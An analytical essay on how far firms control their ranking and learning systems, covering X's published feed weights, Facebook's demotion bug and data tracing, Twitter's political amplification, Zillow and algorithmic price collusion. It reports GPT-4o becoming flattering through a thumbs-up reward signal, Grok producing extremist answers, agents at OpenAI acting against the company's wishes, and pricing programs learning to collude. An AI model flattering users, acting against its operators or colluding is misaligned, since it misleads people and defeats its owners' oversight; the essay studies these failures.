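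An aircraft's autopilot is a less simple case, because the answers differ for the pilot and the airline. The pilot chooses the altitude and heading, can predict the autopilot's normal behaviour and can read the instruments. Taking over in cruise is easy. But many crashes result from faulty sensor data, and then the pilot may have only seconds to notice the problem. In a near-collision, the standard policy is to defer to the automatic system, which coordinates with the other aircraft faster than a person could. The airline, which is the owner here, can't help during such emergencies, but it may control the overall pattern of accidents by studying flight records afterwards, retraining its pilots or grounding the aircraft.

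For a news feed, only the first answer is clear. The firm chose the objective, such as clicks. It could foresee that more people would click, and perhaps that sensational headlines would do well, but probably not which topics would spread or how readers' opinions would change over several years. It learns within minutes if clicks drop, because an alarm goes off, but it may never learn that opinions have changed, because no alarm tracks them. Engineers can change the ranking in an afternoon, but the cost depends on how much of the firm's income comes from the posts that cause the problem, which the firm may have to run an experiment to find out.

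## From hand-written rules to learned models: what engineers still understand

How much a firm controls its feed depends partly on whether its own engineers can say why one post ranks above another. At Facebook they once could. In April 2010 the company showed developers the formula behind its news feed, which became known as EdgeRank. An "edge" was anything a person did to an item, such as posting it, liking it or commenting on it. Each edge added some points to the item's score:

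score = Σ (affinity × weight × decay)

Affinity measured how closely the viewer was connected to the person who acted. The weight depended on the type of action, and the decay factor shrank as the action got older. For example, a close friend's (affinity 0.9) comment on a photo (weight 4) an hour ago (decay 0.8) would add 2.88 points. An acquaintance's (affinity 0.2) like (weight 1) at the same time would add only 0.16. These numbers are invented, but anyone with the real ones could have worked out by hand why the photo was at the top.

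In 2013 Lars Backstrom, the engineering manager for the feed's ranking, told the trade site Marketing Land that the model now had as many as 100,000 weights. Closeness, type of action and age still mattered, but nobody could check a score by hand any more. Other platforms also adopted large learned models. In 2016 three Google engineers, Covington, Adams and Sargin, described a YouTube recommender with about a billion learned parameters, trained on hundreds of billions of examples.

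### Google's readable signals

Google Search deliberately moved more slowly. Some of the evidence comes from government lawyers' notes on a 2025 interview with HJ Kim, a Google engineer. The notes became an exhibit in *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case over the company's search monopoly. Kim said that engineers had hand-crafted the vast majority of Google's signals, the measurements that determine a page's rank, so that they would know what to fix if something broke. The basic signals of whether a page was on topic came from the links pointing to it, the words on it and what users did after clicking on it.

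Hand-crafting still involved data. Engineers might fit a curve to users' clicks or paid evaluators' ratings, then choose the cut-off themselves. Kim contrasted this approach with Microsoft's complex learned functions, which were hard to repair.

Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president for search, testified in 2023 that Google used deep learning in search, but only in limited roles. One such system, RankBrain, adjusted only the top 20 or 30 results. Nayak thought it risky to hand the whole ranking to such a system because the ranking would become very hard to control.

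Google had a motive to stress its engineers' skill, since the government argued that Google's lead came largely from the amount of user data its monopoly gave it. But the point about repairs is plausible anyway, and it matters for the owner-power view. If Google could keep its signals readable, a firm that gives up readable signals for better predictions has chosen to understand its system less well. The lost-control view can still be right about what happens after that choice.

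### Why understanding erodes

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues, also at Google, explained why learned systems are hard to maintain. Their main principle was CACE, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Training sets all of a model's weights together, so changing one input can alter the weights of all the others.

Suppose a model predicts whether a user will reply to a post from two inputs, the number of times she has replied to the author before and the number of minutes she has spent on the author's posts. For most users the two numbers are about equal. The model gives 2 points per reply and 3 per minute. An engineer then removes the minutes and retrains the model, which now gives about 5 points per reply. The weight on replies has more than doubled, although the engineer only removed the other input. A user with four replies and one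 minute used to score 11 and now scores 20. An engineer can predict this effect when there are two inputs, but nobody can predict such effects when there are thousands.

Sculley and colleagues also warned about feedback loops. A feed influences what people click on, and those clicks train its next version. Two systems can affect each other without sharing code. If one chooses the products on a web page and the other chooses the reviews, an improvement to either changes what users do, and therefore what the other learns.

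Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, distinguished three reasons people can't understand an algorithm: firms keep it secret, most people lack the skill to read code, and learned models work at a scale that doesn't suit human reasoning. She illustrated the third with a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The network doesn't divide the job into steps that people would recognise, such as looking for a loop or a horizontal bar, and reading its code doesn't help them understand it.

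Secrecy and lack of skill keep drivers and users from understanding the system, while the firm's engineers still can. Both therefore fit well with the view that algorithmic control gives power to the system's owner. Scale is different because it makes the system harder for the owner to understand too.

### Twitter's code in 2023

Researchers can separate these causes on the social network X because it has published much of its ranking code, first in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) describes a formula much like EdgeRank, except that its weights multiplied the predicted chances of a like, repost, reply or other response. A repost had twice the weight of a like, and a reply that the author then answered had 75 times the weight of a repost. Facebook had adopted a similar points system in 2018.

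Engineers had also written many rules around this formula. A paying subscriber's score could double among people who didn't follow them and quadruple among those who did. According to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, if a user clicked "not interested", the system multiplied the scores of that author's posts by 0.2 for that user, and the penalty faded to nothing over 140 days. On day 70, the multiplier was 0.6. An engineer can read such a rule, predict its effect and change it quickly.

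Being able to read each rule did not mean that anyone understood the whole system. *Twitter Algorithm Review* pointed out that a like seemed to be worth different amounts in different parts of it. The predictions in the 2023 system also already came from a neural network, which the hand-written rules surrounded. The network had about 6,000 inputs by the count in *X Algorithm System Diagram*. Twitter kept the trained network and its data private, and Fortune (2023) noted that much of the system seemed to depend on machine-learning models that the release left undefined.

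### What X removed in 2026, and what it kept

Musk said in January 2026 that the feed had been "purely AI" since November, Social Media Today reported. X published the new code the same month, and its release notes said it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" (X, 2026). Such a feature is an input that an engineer designed, such as a count of how often a user has liked a certain author's posts. The new model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI. It takes the record of what a user has liked, replied to and shared, and learns which parts of it help predict the user's next action.

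X still published the formula that combines the predictions, but left out its weights. It also left out the training data, the trained model and the code for choosing advertisements, according to PPC Land (2026). In May X added a miniature trained model with two layers, along with code for placing advertisements and classifying posts. Aras found in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* that one central part of the May release would not compile, because 16 of its files relied on a helper module that X hadn't included. The release also lacked the instructions given to the model that classifies posts.

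X finally published the weights on 13 August 2026, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, listed them:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
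| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of likes or reports it has received. X added a comment to the code the next day to explain this, because some readers had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. On average, a viewer is less than a thousandth as likely to report a post as to like it. If the chance of a report is one in 10,000, it lowers the post's score by 0.0234 points, which a 4.7% chance of a like would offset.

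Many hand-written rules also remain. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several that apply after the weighted sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75%. Another rule can lift a post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place in the feed. Other rules remove posts altogether, including a filter that X wrote to comply with Brazilian law during the 2026 elections.

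X's claim applies only to the model that predicts what users will do, which no longer uses hand-made inputs. People at X still decide which actions to predict, how much each counts and what happens to the score afterwards. They have lost most of their ability to explain the predictions, and part of that loss had already occurred by 2023.

One design choice even made the new system easier to analyse. The transformer can't compare candidate posts with one another, so its predictions for a post don't depend on which other posts are in the batch, and an engineer can test one post at a time. This removes one source of entanglement, but not the kind Sculley and colleagues described, which arises in training.

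Outsiders can't yet be sure that X runs the code it has published. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk promised to publish the entire codebase and invite independent reviewers to check that it is the code X runs.

### Reversing an order without explaining it

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the weights alone can do. Suppose a feed uses only three predictions, with weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a block. The model has produced these probabilities for two posts:

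| | Like | Reply | Block | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.05 + 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.45 |

Post B ranks first because people are likely to reply to it, although they are also more likely to block its author. If the owner cuts the reply weight to 5, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.15, so A comes first. The order changes at a reply weight of exactly 6. The owner can find this number without knowing why the model predicts so many replies to B.

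But if the owner lowers the reply weight because B's replies are angry, this also lowers the scores of posts that get friendly replies. Suppose post C is a friend's question about where to eat, with a 0.02 chance of a like, a 0.03 chance of a reply and almost no chance of a block. It used to score 0.32, above A. With the lower weight it scores 0.17 and falls below A, so the change meant to reduce anger also demotes a friendly question. To avoid this, the system needs a finer control, which is Ashby's point about having enough different responses.

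X seems to have had this problem. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts that attract attention by making people angry) and that the company had known this. His post appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026). In July, X had increased the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts. Bier called this a "15x boost", but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* interprets the code as adding 15 to the usual 5 when two people follow each other, which makes the weight 20, or four times as much.

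Bier said ragebait had since fallen by an order of magnitude. Nobody outside X has confirmed this, and Engadget's writer saw no such improvement in their own feed. If Bier is right, X found the cause of a harmful effect and greatly reduced the effect by changing one number, without needing to know what the transformer had learned about anger. His statement that X already knew about the problem also suggests the company could have acted sooner. Both points support the owner-power view.

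### A slant by order and a slant by training

An owner can also deliberately change what a feed promotes. In February 2023 Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer that Musk was angry because his post about the Super Bowl had drawn far fewer views than President Biden's. About 80 engineers worked on the problem, and by the next afternoon Twitter had multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. Musk denied that his posts had received more than normal promotion. If the report is accurate, this is a very clear case of an owner's power over a feed, since Musk ordered a change and got it within a day.

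Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, argues in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that Musk no longer needs to give such orders. He says the model learns that posts with many likes, replies and reposts are likely to interest other people. Populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of those reactions, because insults and disinformation provoke both agreement and outrage. The model therefore promotes them, and the feed leans to the right even though no programmer wrote a rule to make it do so.

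Wiedemann also says that the earlier code directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts, which goes further than Messing's reading. Messing found the label "author_is_elon" in the 2023 code among metrics that recorded how often users saw Musk's posts. Such metrics would be useful for monitoring a boost, and Messing mentions reports of one, but the metrics didn't themselves promote his posts.

Wiedemann's argument about training describes a plausible mechanism, not a measured effect. He made it in January 2026, when the weights were still secret. They are now public, and they show that X subtracts points for predicted blocks, mutes and reports, which should hold back some of the angriest posts. But there is some evidence for his argument. In a study that 404 Media described in August 2026, researchers asked volunteers about their values and compared the answers with their feeds. The accounts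 the volunteers followed reflected those values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. This supports the claim that training on reactions can promote things people don't endorse, though it doesn't establish a slant to the right.

A slant that someone ordered leaves a multiplier in the code and dozens of engineers who remember adding it, while a learned slant is spread across millions of numbers and no employee can say they put it there. From outside the company, the two can look identical. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% from around 13 July 2024, the day he endorsed Donald Trump for president. Someone at X could have boosted the posts, the model could have adapted to new behaviour, or far more people could have wanted to read Musk that week.

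The owner has better measurement tools. According to Messing, Twitter also recorded how often users saw posts from lists of prominent Democrats and Republicans, apparently to check whether new features affected the two groups equally. It removed that code from the public release within days. A firm with such records can detect a political slant without understanding its cause, and leaving the slant in place is then the firm's choice.

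### Steering without an explanation

Engineers who can't explain a system's output may therefore still be able to steer it. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it acts on the body. They could see that it lowered a fever, and they could change the dose. Similarly, a platform can try a new setting on a small share of users, compare them with everyone else, and keep the setting if its metrics improve. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted in its analysis of the 2023 code that platforms adjust such weights often.

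Aspirin also shows the limits of trial and error. Researchers didn't link it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children, until around 1980. Trial and error works for effects that appear quickly and that somebody measures, but it can miss effects that are rare, slow or confined to a small group. An explanation would help most with these, because engineers could use it to work out what to look for.

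Some effects are foreseeable without looking inside the model. In 2023 the Knight Institute saw it as a good sign that Twitter apparently didn't predict how long a user would pause over a post, because people can't help staring at trashy content that they would never repost. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that by August 2026 X was giving posts 0.004 points for each predicted second of viewing. In October Musk said that new models would be better at predicting viewing time and whether people read to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). If the feed fills with posts that people stare at and regret, that result will have been foreseeable for more than three years.

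Researchers have made some progress in explaining the models themselves. One method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of numbers, most of them zero at any moment. Ideally each number stands for something a person can name, such as a film genre. Klenitskiy and colleagues (2025) applied this method to transformers that recommend the next item in a sequence. The new numbers were easier to interpret than the model's original activity, and turning them up or down changed the recommendations in the expected direction. X's weights don't offer this kind of control, because they act only on the finished predictions. But the work used public research data, and a film genre is much easier to find than a tendency to make people angry. No one had published a comparable account of a large platform's live model by 2026.

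Others have tried to build feeds that people can understand from the start. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets users see how it ranks posts and change the ranking. Its makers don't depend on the feed for advertising income, so they can accept a ranking that holds people's attention less well.

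## Cases in which companies failed to foresee or steer their own systems

Trial and error lets a firm steer a system it can't explain, as long as somebody notices the effect and has a setting that changes it. In several documented cases, nobody noticed the effect or no such setting existed. The view that firms have lost control is strongest in cases where an unexpected effect hurt the firm or its checks missed it. Facebook's 2018 ranking change is a weaker example because the company's staff warned about its effects.

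### Facebook's ranking fault of 2021

Facebook demotes many posts it considers harmful instead of deleting them, lowering their scores so that fewer people see them. In October 2021 this stopped working properly. Accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged for misinformation got up to 30% more views. The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The Verge obtained an internal report on the incident, and the AI Incident Database's copy of *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022) gives the details.

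Engineers noticed the surge in misinformation that October but couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, came back several times, and ended only when they fixed a software bug on 11 March 2022. The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect for about two years.

The internal report said the fault had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". The share of views that were actually harmful may have been much smaller. If flagged accounts made up 1% of views, for example, a 30% rise would bring them to 1.3%. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, with small and temporary effects on its metrics. Its spokesman also said The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug, according to TechHQ. But Facebook's staff had put it in their second most serious class of incident.

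Facebook clearly wanted these posts to get fewer views, and it could hardly have foreseen what a dormant bug would do. It noticed the extra views quickly because it was counting them, but took five months to find the cause. In the meantime, it could still have used the cruder remedy of deleting the flagged posts, although its rules allowed many of them and users would surely have complained.

One bug can't prove the claim in the title of *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022), since small programs have bugs too, but Facebook's size may help explain why this one took so long to find.

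### Data that Facebook could not trace

In 2021, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team wrote in an internal memo that they lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability over how our systems use data". European law requires companies to collect personal data for specific purposes and not to reuse it for incompatible ones. Without that control, the company couldn't confidently promise a regulator that it would not use certain data for a certain purpose. The engineers compared the data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake, and asked how to get the ink back into the bottle.

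Vice, which obtained the memo, also recalled an earlier case of such reuse, in which Facebook asked users for phone numbers to protect their accounts, then used the numbers to suggest friends and let advertisers use them too. If one program copied those numbers into a table of contacts, another used the table to sort people into groups, and a third picked advertisements for each group, deleting the numbers from the table would leave the groups unchanged. The engineer who runs the advertising program might not know that the groups were based on phone numbers.

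Two Facebook engineers gave similar evidence in a lawsuit in March 2022. A court-appointed expert asked what personal data about 55 of the company's subsystems held. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, replied that no single person could answer and it would take "a significant team effort" to find out. He said Facebook's engineers rarely drew diagrams of where data went, and the code often served as its own documentation. Meta responded that it was unsurprising that one engineer didn't know where all user data was (The Intercept, 2022).

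That reply is reasonable up to a point, since probably no one at a large hospital knows where every patient record is either. But the memo's complaint was about the company as a whole, and Facebook's representatives told Vice that the company did not have technical control over every piece of data. They denied that the memo showed any breach of the law and pointed to existing controls, such as a flag that stays attached to data when a user opts out of its use for advertising.

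By 2021 Facebook lacked control over some uses of its data, largely because of its own choices. Its engineers blamed "open systems and open culture", which had presumably made it easier for teams to build new products. A former employee told Vice that the confusion was also convenient, because the company could plausibly claim not to know what data it had.

Meta has since built a system called Policy Zones to trace and limit these flows. An engineer attaches a label to a dataset, such as one for messaging data. When another engineer writes a query, software identifies which datasets the query reads and where the results will go. If the destination lacks the required label, or the label doesn't permit the purpose, the system blocks the query or prompts the engineer to fix it. New data therefore inherits the restrictions of the data it came from.

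Under this method, a program that accidentally reads a restricted dataset can spread the restriction to everything it produces, so engineers need a safe way to remove labels. Enforcing a new label can also break existing products, so they simulate its effects first. Meta (2025) reported that the system analysed tens of millions of data flows a day. Four years after the memo, the company was still investing in making the tools easier to use. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025), a talk by a Meta engineer, covers early versions that failed. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis*, a later talk by two colleagues, Jha and Aydin, describes a map of the company's data with billions of links.

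Meta made a profit of about $39 billion in 2021, so it could surely afford this repair work. But it couldn't pay to have the work done quickly, and until the work was finished, Meta could not be sure of keeping some of its promises.

### Twitter's unexplained political slant

When Twitter began using learned models to rank its home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Researchers at the company later used this group to measure whether the ranking favoured some politicians. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared users on the two feeds, using posts from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. An amplification of 50% meant that people with the ranked feed were 50% more likely to see a post from a given party.

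In six of the seven countries, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was largest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Only Germany showed no significant difference. The researchers found no sign that the ranking favoured the far left or far right over moderate parties.

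The link between amplification and party disappeared at the level of individual politicians. This is possible because a party's reach counts each user only once. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and on the old feed both politicians in each party reach the same 100 people. The ranked feed treats all four politicians alike, doubling each one's audience to 200. If one party's politicians still share an audience, that party reaches 200 people, an amplification of 100%. If the other party's politicians now have no audience in common, it reaches 400, an amplification of 300%.

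Huszár and colleagues could not say what caused the slant, but suggested that the parties' different strategies on Twitter might be part of the answer. Gizmodo quoted Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's work on machine learning ethics, as saying of how people would use the site, "we can't model for that". She and Belli wrote that amplification is a problem if it comes from how the company built the algorithm rather than from how people interact with it. Twitter would need to find the cause to know which it was.

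This case is an exception to the idea that an owner can steer a system without knowing why it behaves as it does. Twitter could presumably have lowered the scores of Canadian Conservatives until the two parties' figures matched. But that would have cut the party's reach on ranked feeds by nearly half, and without knowing the cause, Twitter couldn't tell whether it was removing an unfair advantage or punishing a party for writing posts that people liked. It could also have returned everyone to the old feed, losing an unknown amount of engagement.

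Outside researchers had even less data. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (2025) notes that researchers who don't know which posts users saw can't separate what users chose to share from what the ranking had shown them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) found that Twitter's ranking amplified partisan and angry posts compared with a chronological feed. This amplification might be part of the mechanism, but it doesn't explain why the right gained more than the left.

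Even the size of the slant is uncertain. The chronological feed depends on which accounts people follow, and Twitter's recommendations had influenced those choices for years. In a simulation by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a system gave some accounts an unfair boost long enough for them to collect extra followers. The usual comparison between the algorithmic and chronological feeds then showed almost no amplification, because those followers had already raised the accounts' reach in the chronological feed.

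In November 2022, soon after buying Twitter, Musk chose to lay off most of Chowdhury's team, which was trying to explain the slant, though the slant itself may have surprised the previous owner.

### Zillow's expensive houses

Zillow, an American property website, lost money on its own system in a way that seems close to Wiener's bottle factory. In 2018 it began buying homes to repair and resell. Its models estimated a house's value and how it would change before resale, and Zillow made an offer. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes, sold only 3,032 and lost about $304 million on the program, according to Michigan Public (2021). That November it closed the home-buying business and announced it would cut a quarter of its staff.

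Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had expected. Fortune (2021) reported that Zillow had paused buying homes two weeks earlier and blamed a shortage of workers to repair them.

Investors who sued Zillow alleged instead that the company had fallen behind its buying targets and started a program called Project Ketchup to catch up. They said managers then raised offers well above the price that the algorithm and Zillow's own pricing analysts had suggested. *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) recounts the claim that these increases averaged 4 to 8% between early summer and August 2021. A later order by the same court (2024) describes increases of up to 7%. The investors also said that Zillow had pushed its contractors' pay so low that they refused jobs,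 which left it with a backlog of unrepaired homes.

If a typical house cost $350,000, an extra 4 to 8% would add $14,000 to $28,000 per house, or $136 million to $271 million over 9,680 houses. Zillow probably didn't pay the extra on all of them, but the increases could explain a large part of the quarter's loss. The total damage was larger. The investors' *Brief in Opposition* (Hagens Berman, 2026) puts Zillow's write-downs at over $568 million.

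No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case, subject to a judge's approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*).

Zillow is a poor example of lost control on either account. If the investors are right, people overrode the software to meet a sales target and could have foreseen that they would overpay. If Barton is right, the model predicted the housing market badly, but Zillow still decided how many houses to buy based on those predictions. It noticed the losses within months and stopped buying. Closing the business was painful, but the company survived.

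### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company wanted the model to be more helpful, but it became excessively flattering. The model praised bad ideas, and OpenAI later said it had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI published an explanation on 2 May. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

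In an invented example, a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 points on the main signal and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 6 and has a 90% chance. If a thumbs-up adds 2 points, the honest answer has the higher expected score, 9 to 7.8. If it adds 10, the flattering answer has the higher expected score, 15 to 13, even if nobody at the company wants flattery.

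The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. Choosing changes by trial and error would therefore have kept this one. Complaints spread over the weekend. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

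OpenAI chose the reward signals and could have foreseen the general problem, since researchers had already shown that training on people's approval can produce flattery. It learned of the effect within days and could easily reverse it, so this was at most a brief loss of control.

OpenAI found it harder to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested that they missed the old model, and the company soon brought it back for paying customers.

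### Grok and its owner's instructions

Musk had more trouble with Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X, and some of it came from his own staff. In February 2025 an employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI said the employee had done this without approval. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and the company again blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In both cases Grok largely did what its instructions said, so if xAI's account is accurate, the firm had failed to control who could write them.

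In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this a "major fail" and said he was working on it. In early July xAI changed Grok's instructions, and on 8 July the chatbot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said the faulty instructions had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok copy the tone of users' posts, including extremist ones.

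Musk then complained that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both left-wing answers and MechaHitler. He said he had spent several hours on the instructions and failed to solve the problem because there was too much "garbage" in the underlying model. This is unusually direct evidence for the lost-control view, since the owner himself tried to get a particular result and failed. It also illustrates Ashby's point about variety. A few sentences of instructions affect every conversation, so a line meant to change how Grok talks about politics can also change how it replies to a neo-Nazi.

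Musk still had some influence over Grok. *The New York Times* tested several versions on political questions and reported in September 2025 that xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. Musk could push Grok in roughly the direction he wanted, but with large errors. That November, Grok told users that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, which Musk blamed on people manipulating it with their prompts.

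### Which failures repair reaches

These cases fall into four kinds. A fault is a mistake in the software that stops it doing what its engineers intended. A side effect is something unplanned that the software does while also working as designed. Unmapped complexity means the firm doesn't know how the parts of its system fit together. Unwanted agent behaviour means a system, which here can be a chatbot, acts or speaks in ways its owner is trying to prevent.

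| Case | Kind | Chose the objective? | Could foresee the effect? | Learned of it? | Could change it at a bearable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's ranking | Fault | Yes | No | Quickly, but not the cause | Only crudely for five months |
| Facebook's data | Unmapped complexity | Yes | In general | By 2021 | Yes, but only over years |
| Twitter's slant | Side effect | Yes | Perhaps | By 2021 | Only crudely |
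| Zillow's losses | Side effect, if Barton is right | Yes | Largely | Within months | Yes |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Side effect | Yes | In general | Within days | Yes |
| Grok's answers | Unwanted agent behaviour | Yes | In part | Within hours or days | Single episodes, but not the pattern |

More serious cases came in 2026. In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had acted against the company's wishes. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. California has since sued the company.

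Supporters of the owner-power view can reply that firms corrected most of the older failures once they noticed them. This reply is good for GPT-4o and Zillow, where the owners had control by feedback, and fairly good for Facebook's bug.

But the known cases are a biased sample, because they include only failures that someone noticed. Facebook caught its bug because it tracked views of misinformation, and Twitter could measure its slant because it had set aside a control group four years before the posts in the study. A company that did neither could have the same problems without knowing. The share of known failures that firms have repaired is therefore weak evidence of how many failures exist. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team, told The Verge that bugs were inevitable in a system of that size, but asked how people outside the company would know about them.

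Repairs also seem fastest when a company can return to an earlier version. OpenAI still had the previous GPT-4o, so it didn't need to understand everything that had gone wrong with the new one. Facebook had no earlier map of its data to restore and had to start making one. Twitter still had its chronological feed, but going back to it would have removed the whole ranking system, including the parts that users and advertisers liked.

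Agents may be harder to repair because their failures vary. xAI ended each of Grok's episodes fairly quickly, but removing the instructions that had led Grok to call itself MechaHitler did not stop it from later comparing Musk with LeBron James.

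## Effects that no one ordered and the owner profits from

Musk wanted Grok to stop praising Hitler, and OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to stop flattering people, but a firm has much less reason to look into an effect that makes it money. If a system raises profits at customers' expense in a way that nobody at the firm planned, it is hard to say whether the owner is in control, because the owner neither asked for the effect nor objects to it. This may have happened with pricing programs that keep prices high and with social feeds that show people angry posts.

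### Pricing programs that punish price cuts

Economists call high prices collusion only when each firm expects its rivals to punish a price cut, so that none gains by undercutting. People find this hard to arrange without talking to each other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs could learn to collude by themselves.

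In their simulation, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. The competitive price is about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. In every round, each firm's program picks one of 15 prices. It remembers only the two prices from the round before, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each situation and each price it could charge, it keeps an estimate of the profit that will follow, which makes a table of 3,375 numbers. It learns like this:

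1. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate for the current situation, but sometimes picks one at random. Random picks are very common at first and become rarer.
2. It sees how much profit it made in that round.
3. It updates the estimate for the price it picked. In the main experiment, the new estimate was 0.85 × the old one + 0.15 × (this round's profit + δ × the best estimate for the new situation). Here δ is a number below 1 that makes later profits count for less.

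Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices, but they still learned to charge well above the competitive price. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, their profits averaged 85% in the main experiment, and between 70% and 90% when Calvano and colleagues varied how the programs learned. With 100 potential customers, each firm would earn about 22.3 a round under competition and 33.8 under monopoly, so 85% means about 32. Profits still reached 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

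To see why the prices stayed up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Suppose both programs have settled on 1.78, where each earns about 32.3. If one drops to 1.60, it takes some of its rival's customers and earns about 35.5. In the next round the rival drops to about 1.54, and if the first program charges roughly the same, each earns only 25. The first program has then gained 3.2 in one round and lost 7.3 in the next, and prices usually take five to seven rounds to recover. Such cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the programs had no memory, and so couldn't punish a price cut, they priced close to the competitive level. This is good evidence that they had learned to collude and weren't just bad at setting prices.

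But the pricing programs learned very slowly. In one typical setting, learning took 850,000 rounds, or about eight years if they set a price every five minutes. What a program had learned also depended on its partner. When the researchers paired a program with a new partner, the gain fell from 85% to about 20% before it recovered. So in 2020 it was unclear whether any of this would happen in a real market.

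### German petrol stations

Germany was a good place to look because its petrol stations have to disclose their prices and learning software became widely available to them in 2017. Nobody published a list of the stations that bought it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, searched for stations whose behaviour suddenly changed. They looked at how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came around mid-2017.

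Stations that bought the software might have raised their margins anyway. To account for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software, since a brand's headquarters may subsidize it for reasons unrelated to any single station. This works unless the brand changed something else about its pricing at the same time.

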